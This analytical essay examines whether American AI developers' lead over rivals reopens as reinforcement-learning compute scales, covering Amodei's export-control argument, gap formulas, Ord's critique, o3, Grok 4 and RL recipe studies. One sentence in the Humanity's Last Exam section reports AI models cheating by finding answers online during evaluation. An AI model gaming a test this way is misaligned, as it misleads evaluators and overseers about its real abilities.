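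## Amodei's argument that the gap would reopen

Days after R1 came out, Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had caught up when doing so was unusually easy, and that this period would soon end. He said several companies could match one another while reinforcement learning was cheap, but those with the most chips would pull ahead as budgets grew.

Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with both DeepSeek and OpenAI, and he wrote the essay to defend American restrictions on selling AI chips to China. *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a community article on Hugging Face, pointed out that Anthropic had no reasoning model yet and so had an interest in playing down such models. But Amodei knew what this kind of training cost at Anthropic, and outsiders can now check several of his premises.

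### The crossover point

Amodei wrote that every developer was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He gave no data, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the two sums referred to real models. But the sums fit DeepSeek's later disclosure well, since R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME cost about $202,000.

At such prices, any company with a strong base model could afford to build a reasoning model. Amodei called this a "crossover point", at which a powerful new method is so early on its scaling curve that several companies can produce similar results. The base model was the expensive part, so he considered V3 a bigger achievement than R1, but he thought even V3 only came close to American models seven to ten months older. According to the Hugging Face article, he had judged V3's coding against a newer version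 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would make the comparison less fair to DeepSeek.

Amodei then predicted that spending would rise quickly, to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. About $300 million would be roughly a thousand times R1's $294,000. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, but he expected developers to spend the savings on better models.

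*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) names two effects of falling costs. The "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of capability, and the "performance effect" lets the biggest spenders reach new levels first. R1 frightened investors because of the access effect, whereas Amodei's argument relies on the performance effect.

His last premise was that export controls would greatly widen the major American companies' lead in chips in the next generation of data centres. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s), worth about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the American companies had two to three times as many. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to build. He argued that smugglers might hide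 $1 billion of trade, but hardly $10 billion or $100 billion. Soon afterwards he told Jordan Schneider, of the newsletter ChinaTalk, that DeepSeek would stay near the frontier only if it could get many more chips.

### When higher spending widens a gap

Amodei wrote that companies' ability to match one another would disappear "as everyone moves further up the scaling curve". This does not follow from higher spending alone. He gave no formula for the gap, but a simple one shows what else his conclusion needs. Suppose that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds b points to a model's score, and that two developers have equally good base models and methods. If the leader has k times the follower's RL compute, then:

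score gap = b × log₁₀(k)

Only the ratio appears in the formula. To illustrate scaling in general, Amodei imagined a $1 million model that solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model that solves 40 percent and a $100 million model that solves 60 percent. This makes b equal to 20. Developers who spend $10 million and $1 million are then 20 points apart, and they are still 20 points apart after both have multiplied their spending by ten. (These are invented numbers, but the philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, later read a similar slope for reinforcement learning, about 16 points per tenfold increase, off OpenAI's charts for the AIME.)

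For the gap to widen, either the ratio must grow or the leader must gain more points from each increase. If both start with the same score at one unit of RL compute, and the leader gains b₁ points per tenfold increase and the follower b₂, the formula becomes:

score gap = (b₁ − b₂) × log₁₀(leader's RL compute) + b₂ × log₁₀(k)

Now each time both developers increase their compute tenfold, the gap grows by b₁ − b₂ points, even if the ratio of their compute stays constant. A better base model or training recipe can make b₁ and b₂ differ. Amodei did not rely on such a difference, so his argument works only if the ratio grows.

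The gap could grow because developers with different budgets can spend the same amount while training is cheap. In a hypothetical case, the leader can spend at most $1 billion on reinforcement learning and the follower at most $100 million. As the cost of a good run rises from $1 million to $100 million, both can pay for it, so the ratio of their spending stays at 1. When the leader moves on to $1 billion, the ratio rises to 10 and, with b at 20, a gap of 20 points opens. If both budgets then grow at the same rate, the gap stays at 20 points.

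This supports Amodei's idea of a temporary crossover point, but it limits how far the gap can reopen. The RL compute ratio stops rising as it approaches the ratio of total compute, unless the leader's share of the world's chips keeps growing. With the two- to threefold difference in chips that Amodei guessed for early 2025, the gap would be only 6 to 10 points. If the leader had a million chips and the follower still had 50,000, the gap would be 26 points. Most of the gap he expected therefore depends on the chip ratio growing, and so on the export controls he was defending.

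### From compute ratio to lag

The same compute ratio can mean a short lag or a long one, depending on how fast compute grows. If both developers' RL compute grows by a factor of g each year, the follower's lag is:

lag in years = log₁₀(k) ÷ log₁₀(g)

Tenfold growth every four months gives g = 1,000. The table compares that rate with fourfold growth a year, again with b = 20.

| Compute ratio | Score gap | Lag at tenfold every four months | Lag at fourfold a year |
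|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 1 month | 6 months |
| 3 | 10 points | 2 months | 10 months |
| 10 | 20 points | 4 months | 20 months |
| 100 | 40 points | 8 months | 40 months |

Epoch AI forecast in May 2025 that growth would slow in about this way. Judging by the step from o1 to o3, RL compute was then growing tenfold every few months. It could grow that fast only while it was a small part of total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year. Once RL compute was close to the total, perhaps within a year, it could grow no faster than the total. Epoch AI also warned that developers might run short of suitable problems before then.

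The timing depends on the starting point. Epoch AI based its starting point partly on Erdil's estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶. Growing tenfold every four months, reinforcement learning would reach that level in about 11 months, allowing for growth in total training compute. R1's disclosed settings imply only about 10²² FLOP, which would lengthen the time to about 20 months. OpenAI may well have started from a higher level than DeepSeek, so the lower figure for R1 does not refute the forecast.

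A slowdown helps Amodei's case if one measures the gap in time. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's total compute, and the two have been level in reinforcement learning so far. The follower reaches its limit first and slows to fourfold growth a year. The leader continues at the old rate for about five months, until it reaches its own limit with ten times the follower's RL compute. From then on, the follower is 20 months behind. The score gap, however, stops growing once the leader slows.

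The lag depends on how fast compute grows. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, in which case a tenfold deficit would mean a lag of 17 months. In a February 2026 interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that compute was growing threefold a year, which would make the lag 25 months. Growth could slow further. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Once they use a large share of that supply, their growth will depend on how fast the supply expands. Slower growth would lengthen the lag for a given compute ratio, but it would also make it harder for the leaders to increase that ratio.

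All these lag estimates assume that methods don't change. If methods improve and both developers can use the improvements immediately, the follower reaches any given score sooner. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that better algorithms multiply the effective compute of language models by 2.8 a year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in actual compute, that would cut the lag for a tenfold deficit from 20 months to about 11. Improvements that the leader keeps secret lengthen the lag. If the leader's methods are twice as efficient as the follower's, the effect is the same as doubling the compute gap, which adds six months at fourfold growth.

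### Diminishing returns

Ord objected in October 2025 that developers had been able to scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute only because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, an increase of about 9 percent. Once the two stages use equal compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and every later one multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord thought the leading developers might manage one more increase that added little to the total.

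Amodei told Patel that performance rises with the logarithm of training time on a wide range of RL tasks, as it does in pretraining. This counters the view that the gains have stopped or are confined to mathematics contests, but it does not answer Ord, who also assumes that each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. Amodei and Ord disagree about whether the next increase is worth its price. In his 2025 essay, Amodei compared the effect of another tenfold increase to the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD, and he expected companies to pay for it.

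The price of each increase matters more to the gap between developers than the slope does. A low value of b shrinks the score gap at any compute ratio, but it has no effect on the lag, because b does not appear in the formula for the lag. Rising prices could widen the gap by excluding developers who cannot multiply their whole training budget by five, as Amodei expected, or narrow it by giving the leader a reason to stop, since a follower that kept spending would then catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, rising to between $1 billion and $10 billion for the next generation, and warns that companies may cut investment sharply if revenue does not follow. Amodei's conclusion therefore also requires that leading companies earn or raise enough money to keep spending.

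### Copying

The formulas treat each developer as working alone, but followers can learn from leaders. In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up by inventing better methods, reproducing the leader's methods or training on the outputs of the leader's models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

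Inventing better methods probably does not offset a follower's compute disadvantage, because testing them takes a lot of compute and the richest companies also pay the highest salaries. Reproducing a method saves some research costs, but leaders can copy followers too, especially those that publish their models. A follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leader moved further ahead. Distillation, which means training on a leader's outputs, looked more effective. Epoch AI guessed that it reduces the compute disadvantage by a factor of several, but less than tenfold. If the factor were four, a compute ratio of 10 would be equivalent to one of 2.5. With b at 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, the score gap would fall from 20 points to 8. If compute grew fourfold a year, the lag would fall from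 20 months to 8.

That would leave a gap, but a much smaller one than the chip counts suggest. Anthropic now treats copying as a major reason Chinese developers have stayed close. In *2028* (2026), the company credits their talent, their access to American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and distillation from American models. It argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing off this access to chips and models. This is a plausible defence of Amodei's argument, but it comes from an interested party and is hard to test, because a widening gap could be taken as proof that the controls work and a narrow one as proof that they have loopholes. Separating the effects of chips and copying would require measuring how much each contributes.

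In his interview with Patel, Amodei predicted that the industry would have three or perhaps four leading companies, as cloud computing does, because entry requires so much capital and expertise. He said this could change if AI models can build new models themselves, since that ability might spread throughout the economy, but he expected this only long after AI had reached the level of his "country of geniuses". Patel objected that few technologies seem to spread as fast as improvements in AI algorithms. Amodei replied that coding was moving fast but some other parts of AI research were not, and that once AI models build their successors, the whole economy will move at much the same pace. His reply does not settle how quickly followers can adopt the leaders' methods.

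### Saturated tests

The formula for the score gap fails near a test's ceiling, where a follower can catch up in points even while it falls further behind in compute. Gundlach and colleagues modelled an extreme case in pretraining, comparing models by their error at predicting text. The leader's spending grows 3.6-fold a year and the follower's stays at $1,000, but both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The gap in error grows at first, then shrinks towards zero. It peaks after a little over three years under one published estimate of how error falls with compute, and after about ten years under an older estimate.

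Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) generalised this result in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They proved that if both developers' effective compute grows exponentially, the gap on any measure with an upper limit eventually disappears, even if the leader's compute grows faster. Under a mild condition on the shape of the curve, the gap on a measure without a limit persists unless the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A score that keeps gaining b points for every tenfold increase in compute grows much faster than that, so a follower with slower compute growth would keep falling further behind.

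The gap between two models can shrink on one kind of measure while it grows on the other. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and a model must get every one right. A follower that fails on 1 percent of steps completes 90 percent of ten-step tasks, and a leader with half that error rate completes 95 percent. The follower has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and the leader one of 138. If both later cut their error rates to a tenth, the gap on ten-step tasks shrinks from 5 points to half a point. But the tasks they can finish half the time now have 693 and 1,386 steps, so the leader's advantage in steps has grown tenfold. A user who needs only short tasks will hardly notice the difference between the two models, but it will matter to one who wants to hand over whole projects.

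A closing score gap is therefore poor evidence against Amodei's argument unless the best models still score well below the test's maximum. It is also unclear how far the result for pretraining applies to reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues expect models to converge because all of them come closer to matching the same body of human text. They are unsure about models that learn from their own output, which might acquire skills that human text does not teach.

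Fogelson and colleagues conclude that where a capability has an upper limit, export controls can delay a rival but cannot hold it back permanently. Amodei's argument does not depend on a permanent gap, though. He told Schneider that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend perhaps six months of that making its own systems safe, and that the critical period would be 2026 and 2027, or 2030 at the latest. He also thought a temporary lead might become lasting, because AI systems can help to build better ones. But a two-year lead is demanding. If compute grows fourfold a year, the leader needs 16 times its rival's compute if methods stand still, and about 125 times if both developers share improvements at the 2.8-fold rate.

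## Two tenfold increases: OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4

Reinforcement-learning (RL) compute rose within months of Amodei's essay. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, which was trained with about ten times as much RL compute as o1. In July xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4, which was trained with about ten times as much as Grok 3. OpenAI stayed at or near the top of the rankings over the following year. xAI led briefly, fell well behind, and caught up again only after building a new base model.

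### From o1 to o3

At the launch, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had increased both training compute and reasoning at inference by an order of magnitude, and that performance was still improving. It did not say whether "training compute" included pretraining. Its researchers told reporters that the new models had used more than ten times the training compute of previous versions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches o3 and o4-mini*. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools*, interpreted this as an increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

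A chart in the launch video supports that reading. It plots scores on the AIME, the mathematics exam, against compute, following o1 through three tenfold increases and o3 through one more. The presenters did not explain the compute axis, but Epoch AI argues that it almost certainly shows RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25 percent with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the axis showed total compute, including pretraining, a model with so little would have solved hardly any problems, and OpenAI would have had to test many versions of o1 with most of their pretraining missing.

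Over the four tenfold increases, the score rose from about 26 to 88 percent, an average of 15.5 points per increase. Results on other tests also improved. Outside experts found that o3 made 20 percent fewer major errors than o1 on difficult practical tasks, and it did much better on long software tasks from METR, a group that tests AI agents. With a Python interpreter, o3 scored 98.4 percent on the 2025 AIME, although OpenAI warns against comparing this with scores achieved without tools.

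Besides increasing RL compute, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to search the web, run code and manipulate images, and let the model think for longer. According to Epoch AI, better data or algorithms may also account for most of the progress in reasoning models so far. The extra RL compute therefore probably explains only part of the improvement from o1 to o3. Still, OpenAI took only four months to go from o1 to o3, which put it ahead of R1, a model that had only about matched o1.

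### RL compute against longer answers

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the November 2025 version of Ord's essay, compares two ways of raising a score, using more RL compute during training or more inference compute afterwards. It uses charts from OpenAI's o1 announcement, one for each method, that show AIME scores over about a hundredfold increase in compute. The score rose from about 33 to 66 percent with more RL compute and from about 20 to 80 percent with more inference compute.

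A tenfold increase was therefore worth about 16.5 points in training and 30 points at inference. Dividing the first by the second gives the exchange rate:

16.5 ÷ 30 = 0.55, and 10 to the power 0.55 ≈ 3.5

Ord rounds this down to 3. By this rule, ten times the RL compute improves a model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens, and it takes 10,000 times the RL compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute.

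Later charts from OpenAI fit the rule. At equal scores, o3 needed about a third of o1's tokens, as the rule predicts for a tenfold increase in RL compute. GPT-5, released in August 2025, needed about a third of o3's tokens on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. Ord thinks this fits another tenfold increase, but OpenAI has not confirmed one, and a better base model could have saved as many tokens. The inference half of the rule has wider support. In ARC Prize's tests, for example, o1's score rose by 14.5 points when it used about three times as many tokens, and Ord's slope predicts 15.

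Reinforcement learning makes a model somewhat better at any given answer length, but it also lets the model make good use of much longer answers. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier Claude model that Anthropic probably built it from. The reasoning model was only a little better at the same length, and most of its advantage came from answers about 30 times as long. Unlike training, which is a one-time cost, long answers cost the developer money every time someone uses the model.

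In a forum discussion of the October version, a reader objected that reinforcement learning also raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping, and doubted that Grok 4's base model could match Grok 4 by running for 100 times as long. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes the longer answers productive, but replied that someone still has to pay for them. The exchange rate therefore applies only to models that have already learned to reason, and only while longer answers still help. Within those limits, a follower with a tenth of the leader's RL compute can match the leader's score by letting its model write three times as much.

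Ord had linked the shallow slope to how little information reinforcement learning gets from each unit of compute. Another reader objected that if reinforcement learning were less efficient by a constant factor, the curve would shift along a logarithmic axis without becoming flatter. To flatten it, efficiency would have to fall faster during reinforcement learning than during pretraining. This objection doesn't affect the measured slope, but that slope comes from one company's results on one exam, in the steep middle of what is probably an S-shaped curve.

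### How much training Grok 4 received

xAI says in *Grok 4* (2025) that it ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The Information highlighted the company's statement that it used ten times as much compute for this stage as it had for Grok 3. A chart in the launch video shows the same amount of pretraining for both models, and about as much reinforcement learning as pretraining for Grok 4. That was the largest share of reinforcement learning any leading developer had disclosed.

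According to R&D World, Musk said at the launch that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. The chart does not support the second increase for training as a whole. If pretraining counts as 1 unit, Grok 3 used about 1.1 units in total and Grok 4 used 2, less than twice as much. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, said Grok 4 had used ten times more RL compute than any rival model. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not publish their figures.

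Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's entire training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Using that many hours would take all 200,000 GPUs about 51 days. The cost estimate assumes a rental price of about $2 per GPU-hour, and a second calculation, based on chip depreciation and electricity prices, gives the same total. But both calculations use the same number of GPU-hours, which Epoch AI estimated from details of Grok 3's training and xAI's often vague statements about how much more compute Grok 4 used.

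If half the GPU time went into reinforcement learning, that stage cost about $245 million, roughly 1,200 times as much as R1-Zero's. Less than six months earlier, Amodei had predicted spending in the hundreds of millions.

The chart may count GPU time rather than FLOP. xAI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Processing input uses chips about as efficiently as pretraining does, while producing output resembles generating rollouts. If the fivefold price difference reflects chip utilisation, equal GPU time would mean that reinforcement learning used only about a fifth as many FLOP as pretraining. Denain and Wu's utilisation ranges suggest a ratio closer to a half. In either case, xAI would have spent about the same on each stage.

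### 44 percent and 24 percent on Humanity's Last Exam

xAI presented Grok 4's result on Humanity's Last Exam as proof of its lead. The exam has 2,500 difficult questions in more than 100 academic subjects. xAI announced a score of 44 percent, but the testing company Artificial Analysis measured only 24 percent. The two numbers describe different tests:

| Conditions | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, without tools | 24 |
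| xAI, without tools | 25.4 |
| xAI, with Python and web search | 38.6 |
| xAI, with tools and several agents (Grok 4 Heavy) | 44.4 |
| xAI, Grok 4 Heavy, text-only questions | 50.7 |

Under similar conditions, the company and the independent tester reported nearly the same score. Tools added 13 points. Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model in parallel and compares their answers, added another 6 but used more inference compute.

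With tools, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.9 percent and o3 scored 24.9, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. Without the extra agents, Grok 4 therefore led them by 12 to 14 points. This comparison is uncertain, because a model with web access can sometimes find the exact answer online. OpenAI blocked websites where it had seen its models cheat, and it used another model to look for copied solutions and mark those attempts wrong. Scores with web search depend partly on how strictly each developer guards against copying.

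Other independent tests gave Grok 4 a smaller or less consistent lead. It scored 73 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 70, according to a post reproduced in Ben's Bites' *Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. ARC Prize confirmed Grok 4's results on ARC-AGI with puzzles that xAI had never had access to. On the harder second version, Grok 4 scored 15.9 percent, nearly twice Claude Opus 4's score. But on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Epoch AI found that Grok 4 scored only 12 to 14 percent, while OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 19 percent. Users also told Scientific American that Grok 4 made simple coding mistakes more often than Claude or Gemini.

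### The following year

xAI's lead soon disappeared. By early 2026 Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests in its index with harder ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the top score of 51, as *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported. Scores on the new version are much lower than on the old one, so GPT-5.2's 51 does not mean that it was worse than Grok 4.

On 8 July 2026 Grok 4.5 scored 54 and placed fourth, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). The previous model, Grok 4.3, had scored 38, so until that day xAI had been at least 16 points behind OpenAI.

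xAI had become SpaceXAI that month in connection with its acquisition by Musk's rocket company SpaceX, as SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) explains. Five weeks after Grok 4.5, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 led with 63.

Despite the equal scores, the models differed on long programming tasks. In a table that SpaceXAI published, Grok 4.6 scored 65.9 percent on the software-engineering test DeepSWE, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73 percent. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, they scored 26 and 34.6 percent respectively. OpenAI still led, but SpaceXAI had closed most of the gap in a little over a month.

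### Why Grok 4's lead did not last

A shortage of chips does not explain it. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) report in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that SpaceXAI was selling $26 billion worth of GPU capacity a year to Anthropic and Google. The company had more computing power than it chose to use, and it sold some of the excess to developers whose models had been ahead of its own.

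A tenfold advantage in RL compute never mattered very much, partly because, by Ord's rule, a rival could offset it by letting its model write three times as many tokens. The rival could also make the same tenfold increase, and GPT-5's lower token use suggests that OpenAI may have done so within a month. xAI's chart shows only the share of training compute that went into reinforcement learning. A developer that used five times as much compute as xAI for pretraining could match xAI's RL compute by using only a fifth as much for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

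This explains a small and temporary lead, but not a deficit of 16 points a year later. The base model probably accounts for some of that deficit. xAI had given Grok 4 no more pretraining than Grok 3, whereas SpaceXAI built Grok 4.5 on a newly pretrained model. Musk said the new model had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, the share of correct answers rose from 35 to 52 percent. This gain suggests better pretraining, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards adds few facts.

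But size alone cannot explain the change. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists 1.7 trillion parameters for Grok 4, slightly more than Grok 4.5 had. If both figures are right, xAI used a much smaller model for Grok 4.3, then returned to roughly Grok 4's size with better pretraining.

The training tasks probably mattered as well. For Grok 4, xAI extended its verifiable training data from mathematics and coding to many more subjects, and the model did best on exam questions and puzzles. Anthropic bought more coding environments than any other developer, and Kan and colleagues consider this an important reason for its models' strength in programming. Leading developers pay more than $5,000 for a decent coding task, and Mechanize, a company that makes them, expects an engineer paid more than $400,000 a year to produce about one good task a week.

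SpaceXAI improved its training data and tasks with the help of Cursor, an AI coding company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Grok 4.5 as SpaceXAI's first release since it acquired Cursor. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5*, the two trained the model together on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, including records of how programmers and AI agents work with code. They then used reinforcement learning in realistic environments, on problems that Cursor says it designed to be too hard for even the best existing models. SpaceXAI introduced the new base model, the data and the harder tasks together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed to the 16-point gain.

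Low chip utilisation is a weaker explanation. It may mean that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used less computation than the chart implies, but other developers also have to generate the long rollouts that lower utilisation. xAI reported that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times as efficient, so it had at least worked on the problem.

### What each tenfold increase costs

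The table shows how the dollar cost of each tenfold increase rises for a hypothetical leading developer that spends $250 million on pretraining. That is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 as a whole. The first two rows follow Ord's illustrative guesses for o1 and o3.

| RL cost | Total cost (pretraining = 1) | Total in dollars | Cost of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | 1.01 | $252.5 million | |
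| $25 million | 1.1 | $275 million | $22.5 million |
| $250 million | 2 | $500 million | $225 million |
| $2.5 billion | 11 | $2.75 billion | $2.25 billion |

If Ord's rule holds, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds about 16 points on a test like the AIME, or achieves the same score with a third of the tokens. According to xAI, Grok 4 had already reached the third row of the table.

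A follower with less pretraining reaches the expensive steps sooner. Suppose it spends $25 million on pretraining, a tenth of the leader's budget. Spending another $25 million to match the leader's reinforcement learning doubles the follower's total cost, while the same amount adds only 10 percent to the leader's. Matching $250 million of reinforcement learning brings the follower's total to eleven times its pretraining cost. A smaller model reduces this burden because each rollout costs less to generate, but it may also learn less from each one.

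The follower can instead use more inference compute, but whether this makes sense depends on how many customers it has. For the leader in the table, the last step costs $2.25 billion. Without it, the leader would need three times as many tokens to reach the same scores, so its bill for running the model would triple. If that bill is $3 billion a year, avoiding a rise to $9 billion easily justifies the training. A follower with a bill of $100 million would pay only $200 million a year more for longer answers. It could then keep up with the leader's scores, but each answer would cost three times as much as before, and a comparison at equal inference compute would still show the gap.

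Ord doubts that ordinary customers will pay for much longer answers. Many subscribers pay less than $1 a day, and he thinks most people would not pay more than about $10 a day in the near future. The reader who objected to his essay replied that more training also lets models complete longer and more valuable tasks, for which customers will pay more. Ord accepted that this might happen in some industries, such as programming, but remained sceptical. If the reader is right, the largest developers can pay for at least some of the later steps out of revenue.

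The figures in the table also assume that training methods stay the same. If a developer makes its reinforcement learning six times as efficient, as xAI said it had for its training, the next tenfold increase in useful training requires only 1.7 times the RL compute. Starting from the third row, total compute would rise by a third instead of 450 percent. A follower that discovers or copies the improvement gets the same reduction.

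### Was cheap scaling over?

In October 2025 Ord wrote that developers might get one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 from another tenfold increase in RL compute, and that cheap scaling would then end. In the November version he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase. He estimated that RL compute would need to grow a millionfold to improve models as much as the hundredfold increases in pretraining compute between successive GPT models up to GPT-4. He considered a millionfold increase from a level as high as Grok 4's impossible in the foreseeable future.

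Progress continued in 2026, and developers still relied heavily on reinforcement learning. In July, Kan and colleagues called reinforcement learning the most important scaling law for improving AI at the time, but they meant the supply of tasks as much as the amount of compute. Most of the year's releases also combined several improvements.

Grok 4.6 came closer than most models to a test of further training on the same base model. To make it, SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 for longer on an AI-generated dataset and then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The score rose by 5 points in a month. 9to5Mac reports that the company attributed the gain to longer supplementary training, better engineering data and expanded reinforcement learning, but gave no separate figure for any of them.

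Grok 4.6 also used more inference compute. Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $0.31 per task for Grok 4.5 and $0.84 for Grok 4.6, although the main token prices had not changed. Unless the tests became longer, Grok 4.6 must have processed far more tokens, perhaps nearly three times as many. By Ord's rule, this alone could produce as large a gain as a tenfold increase in RL compute. This fits his view that further gains would come largely from longer and more expensive answers.

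However, gains did not always require more spending per task. Grok 4.5 used over 60 percent fewer output tokens per task than Claude Opus 4.8, which ranked just above it. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of Claude Fable 5 while costing $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Companies were still finding ways to get more from each token, but these comparisons between different developers' models do not show what reinforcement learning contributed.

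Figures for RL compute in 2026 are scarce. One exception is for Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor built before it trained Grok 4.5. Doolpa's *xAI to Supply Tens of Thousands of GPUs to Cursor* (2026) reports that about three quarters of the model's total training compute came from Cursor's own continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. That is about three times as much as went into the base model, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released for anyone to download. This ratio would be well above the equal shares in xAI's chart, but it is unclear how much of Cursor's compute went to reinforcement learning. Cursor could also reach such a high ratio because Moonshot had paid for the original pretraining.

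Ord was right about the compute required. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase takes about 20 months at the fourfold annual growth Epoch AI estimated. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 took four months.

His broader conclusion has held up less well. In October he wrote that the industry may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. After the reader's objection, he conceded that this sounded stronger than he had intended, and in November he wrote only that the industry "may be losing" that ability. Grok 4.5's base model was three times as large as its predecessor's, and it gained 16 points, which suggests that larger models still helped. But Grok 4.5 also used new data and tasks, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from size. No public result from 2026 isolates the effect of another tenfold increase in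 RL compute.

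## Experiments on the training recipe and the base model

A company that releases a new model has usually changed the base model, the training tasks and the amount of RL compute together, so outsiders cannot tell what each contributed. Researchers who work with smaller models can change one of these at a time. Their experiments suggest that two developers can use the same amount of RL compute and get models with very different capabilities if one has a better training recipe (the algorithm and settings of the run) or a better base model.

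### Predicting a run from its first half

In October 2025 Khatri and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, published the first large systematic study of training recipes. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training set. They then fitted their S-shaped curve to the results:

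score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

C is RL compute (here in GPU-hours), R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which half of the total gain is reached, and B is the steepness of the curve.

Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on faster chips. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the second half of the run followed it closely. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5 percent, an M of 10,909 GPU-hours and a B of 1.70.

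If the model started at 30 percent, it could gain at most 34.5 points. At 100,000 GPU-hours, M ÷ C is 0.109, and raising that to the power of 1.70 gives 0.023. The model has then made 1 ÷ 1.023, or about 97.7 percent, of that gain, so its score is 63.7 percent. The same calculation gives 62.1 percent at 50,000 GPU-hours. The second half of the run therefore adds less than 2 points, and a run ten times as long would add less than 1 more.

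By this calculation, the model had made 93 percent of its gain by the halfway point, so predicting the rest was easier than it sounds. But the forecast still depended on the choice of curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, which researchers normally use for pretraining, to the same data, they got a predicted ceiling of 100 percent. A developer who trusted that forecast would have paid for a much longer run and gained almost nothing.

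### Recipes with different ceilings

A recipe can be worse because it is slower or because it has a lower ceiling. A developer can make up for slowness by paying for more RL compute, but no amount of it makes up for a lower ceiling. If one recipe has twice the M of another and is otherwise equal, it needs exactly twice the compute to reach any given score.

Numerical precision is the clearest example. Developers usually generate rollouts with one program and train on them with another. Because of rounding, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This distorts training, because each adjustment depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. MiniMax found that the mismatch was worst in the model's last layer, and fixed it by using 32-bit numbers for that layer in both programs. When Khatri and colleagues added the fix to an early version of their recipe, the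 fitted ceiling rose from 52 to 61 percent, so a developer without the fix would have approached only 52 percent however long it trained.

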